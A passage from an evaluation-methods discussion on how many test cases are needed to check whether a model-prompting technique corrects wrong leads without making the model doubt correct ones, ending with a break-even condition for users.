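where 0.25 is the average of the two error rates. That is 586 cases if each arm gets different ones. Giving both arms the same cases can reduce the number. If the technique corrects 15 percent of the answers and spoils 5 percent, about 155 shared cases would be enough. Running 30 questions ten times each does not count as 300 cases, because a model often makes the same mistake every time.

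A third of the cases should use correct leads, to check whether a technique makes the model doubt everything. This harm is harder to detect, since finding a rise in errors on correct leads from 5 to 10 percent takes about 434 cases per arm. The remaining third should have no lead. Researchers should also log which pages the model found and opened, count how often it declines to answer, and test separate contexts, searches for counter-evidence and likelihood ratings one at a time.

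Users would then have to weigh the results by how often their own first guesses are wrong. Suppose the technique prevents 10 errors per 100 questions when the first guess is wrong and causes 5 per 100 when it is right. If q is the share of first guesses that are wrong, the technique reduces errors overall only if 10q > 5(1 − q), so q must be more than one third. An engineer whose first guesses are right four times out of five would make fewer errors without it.
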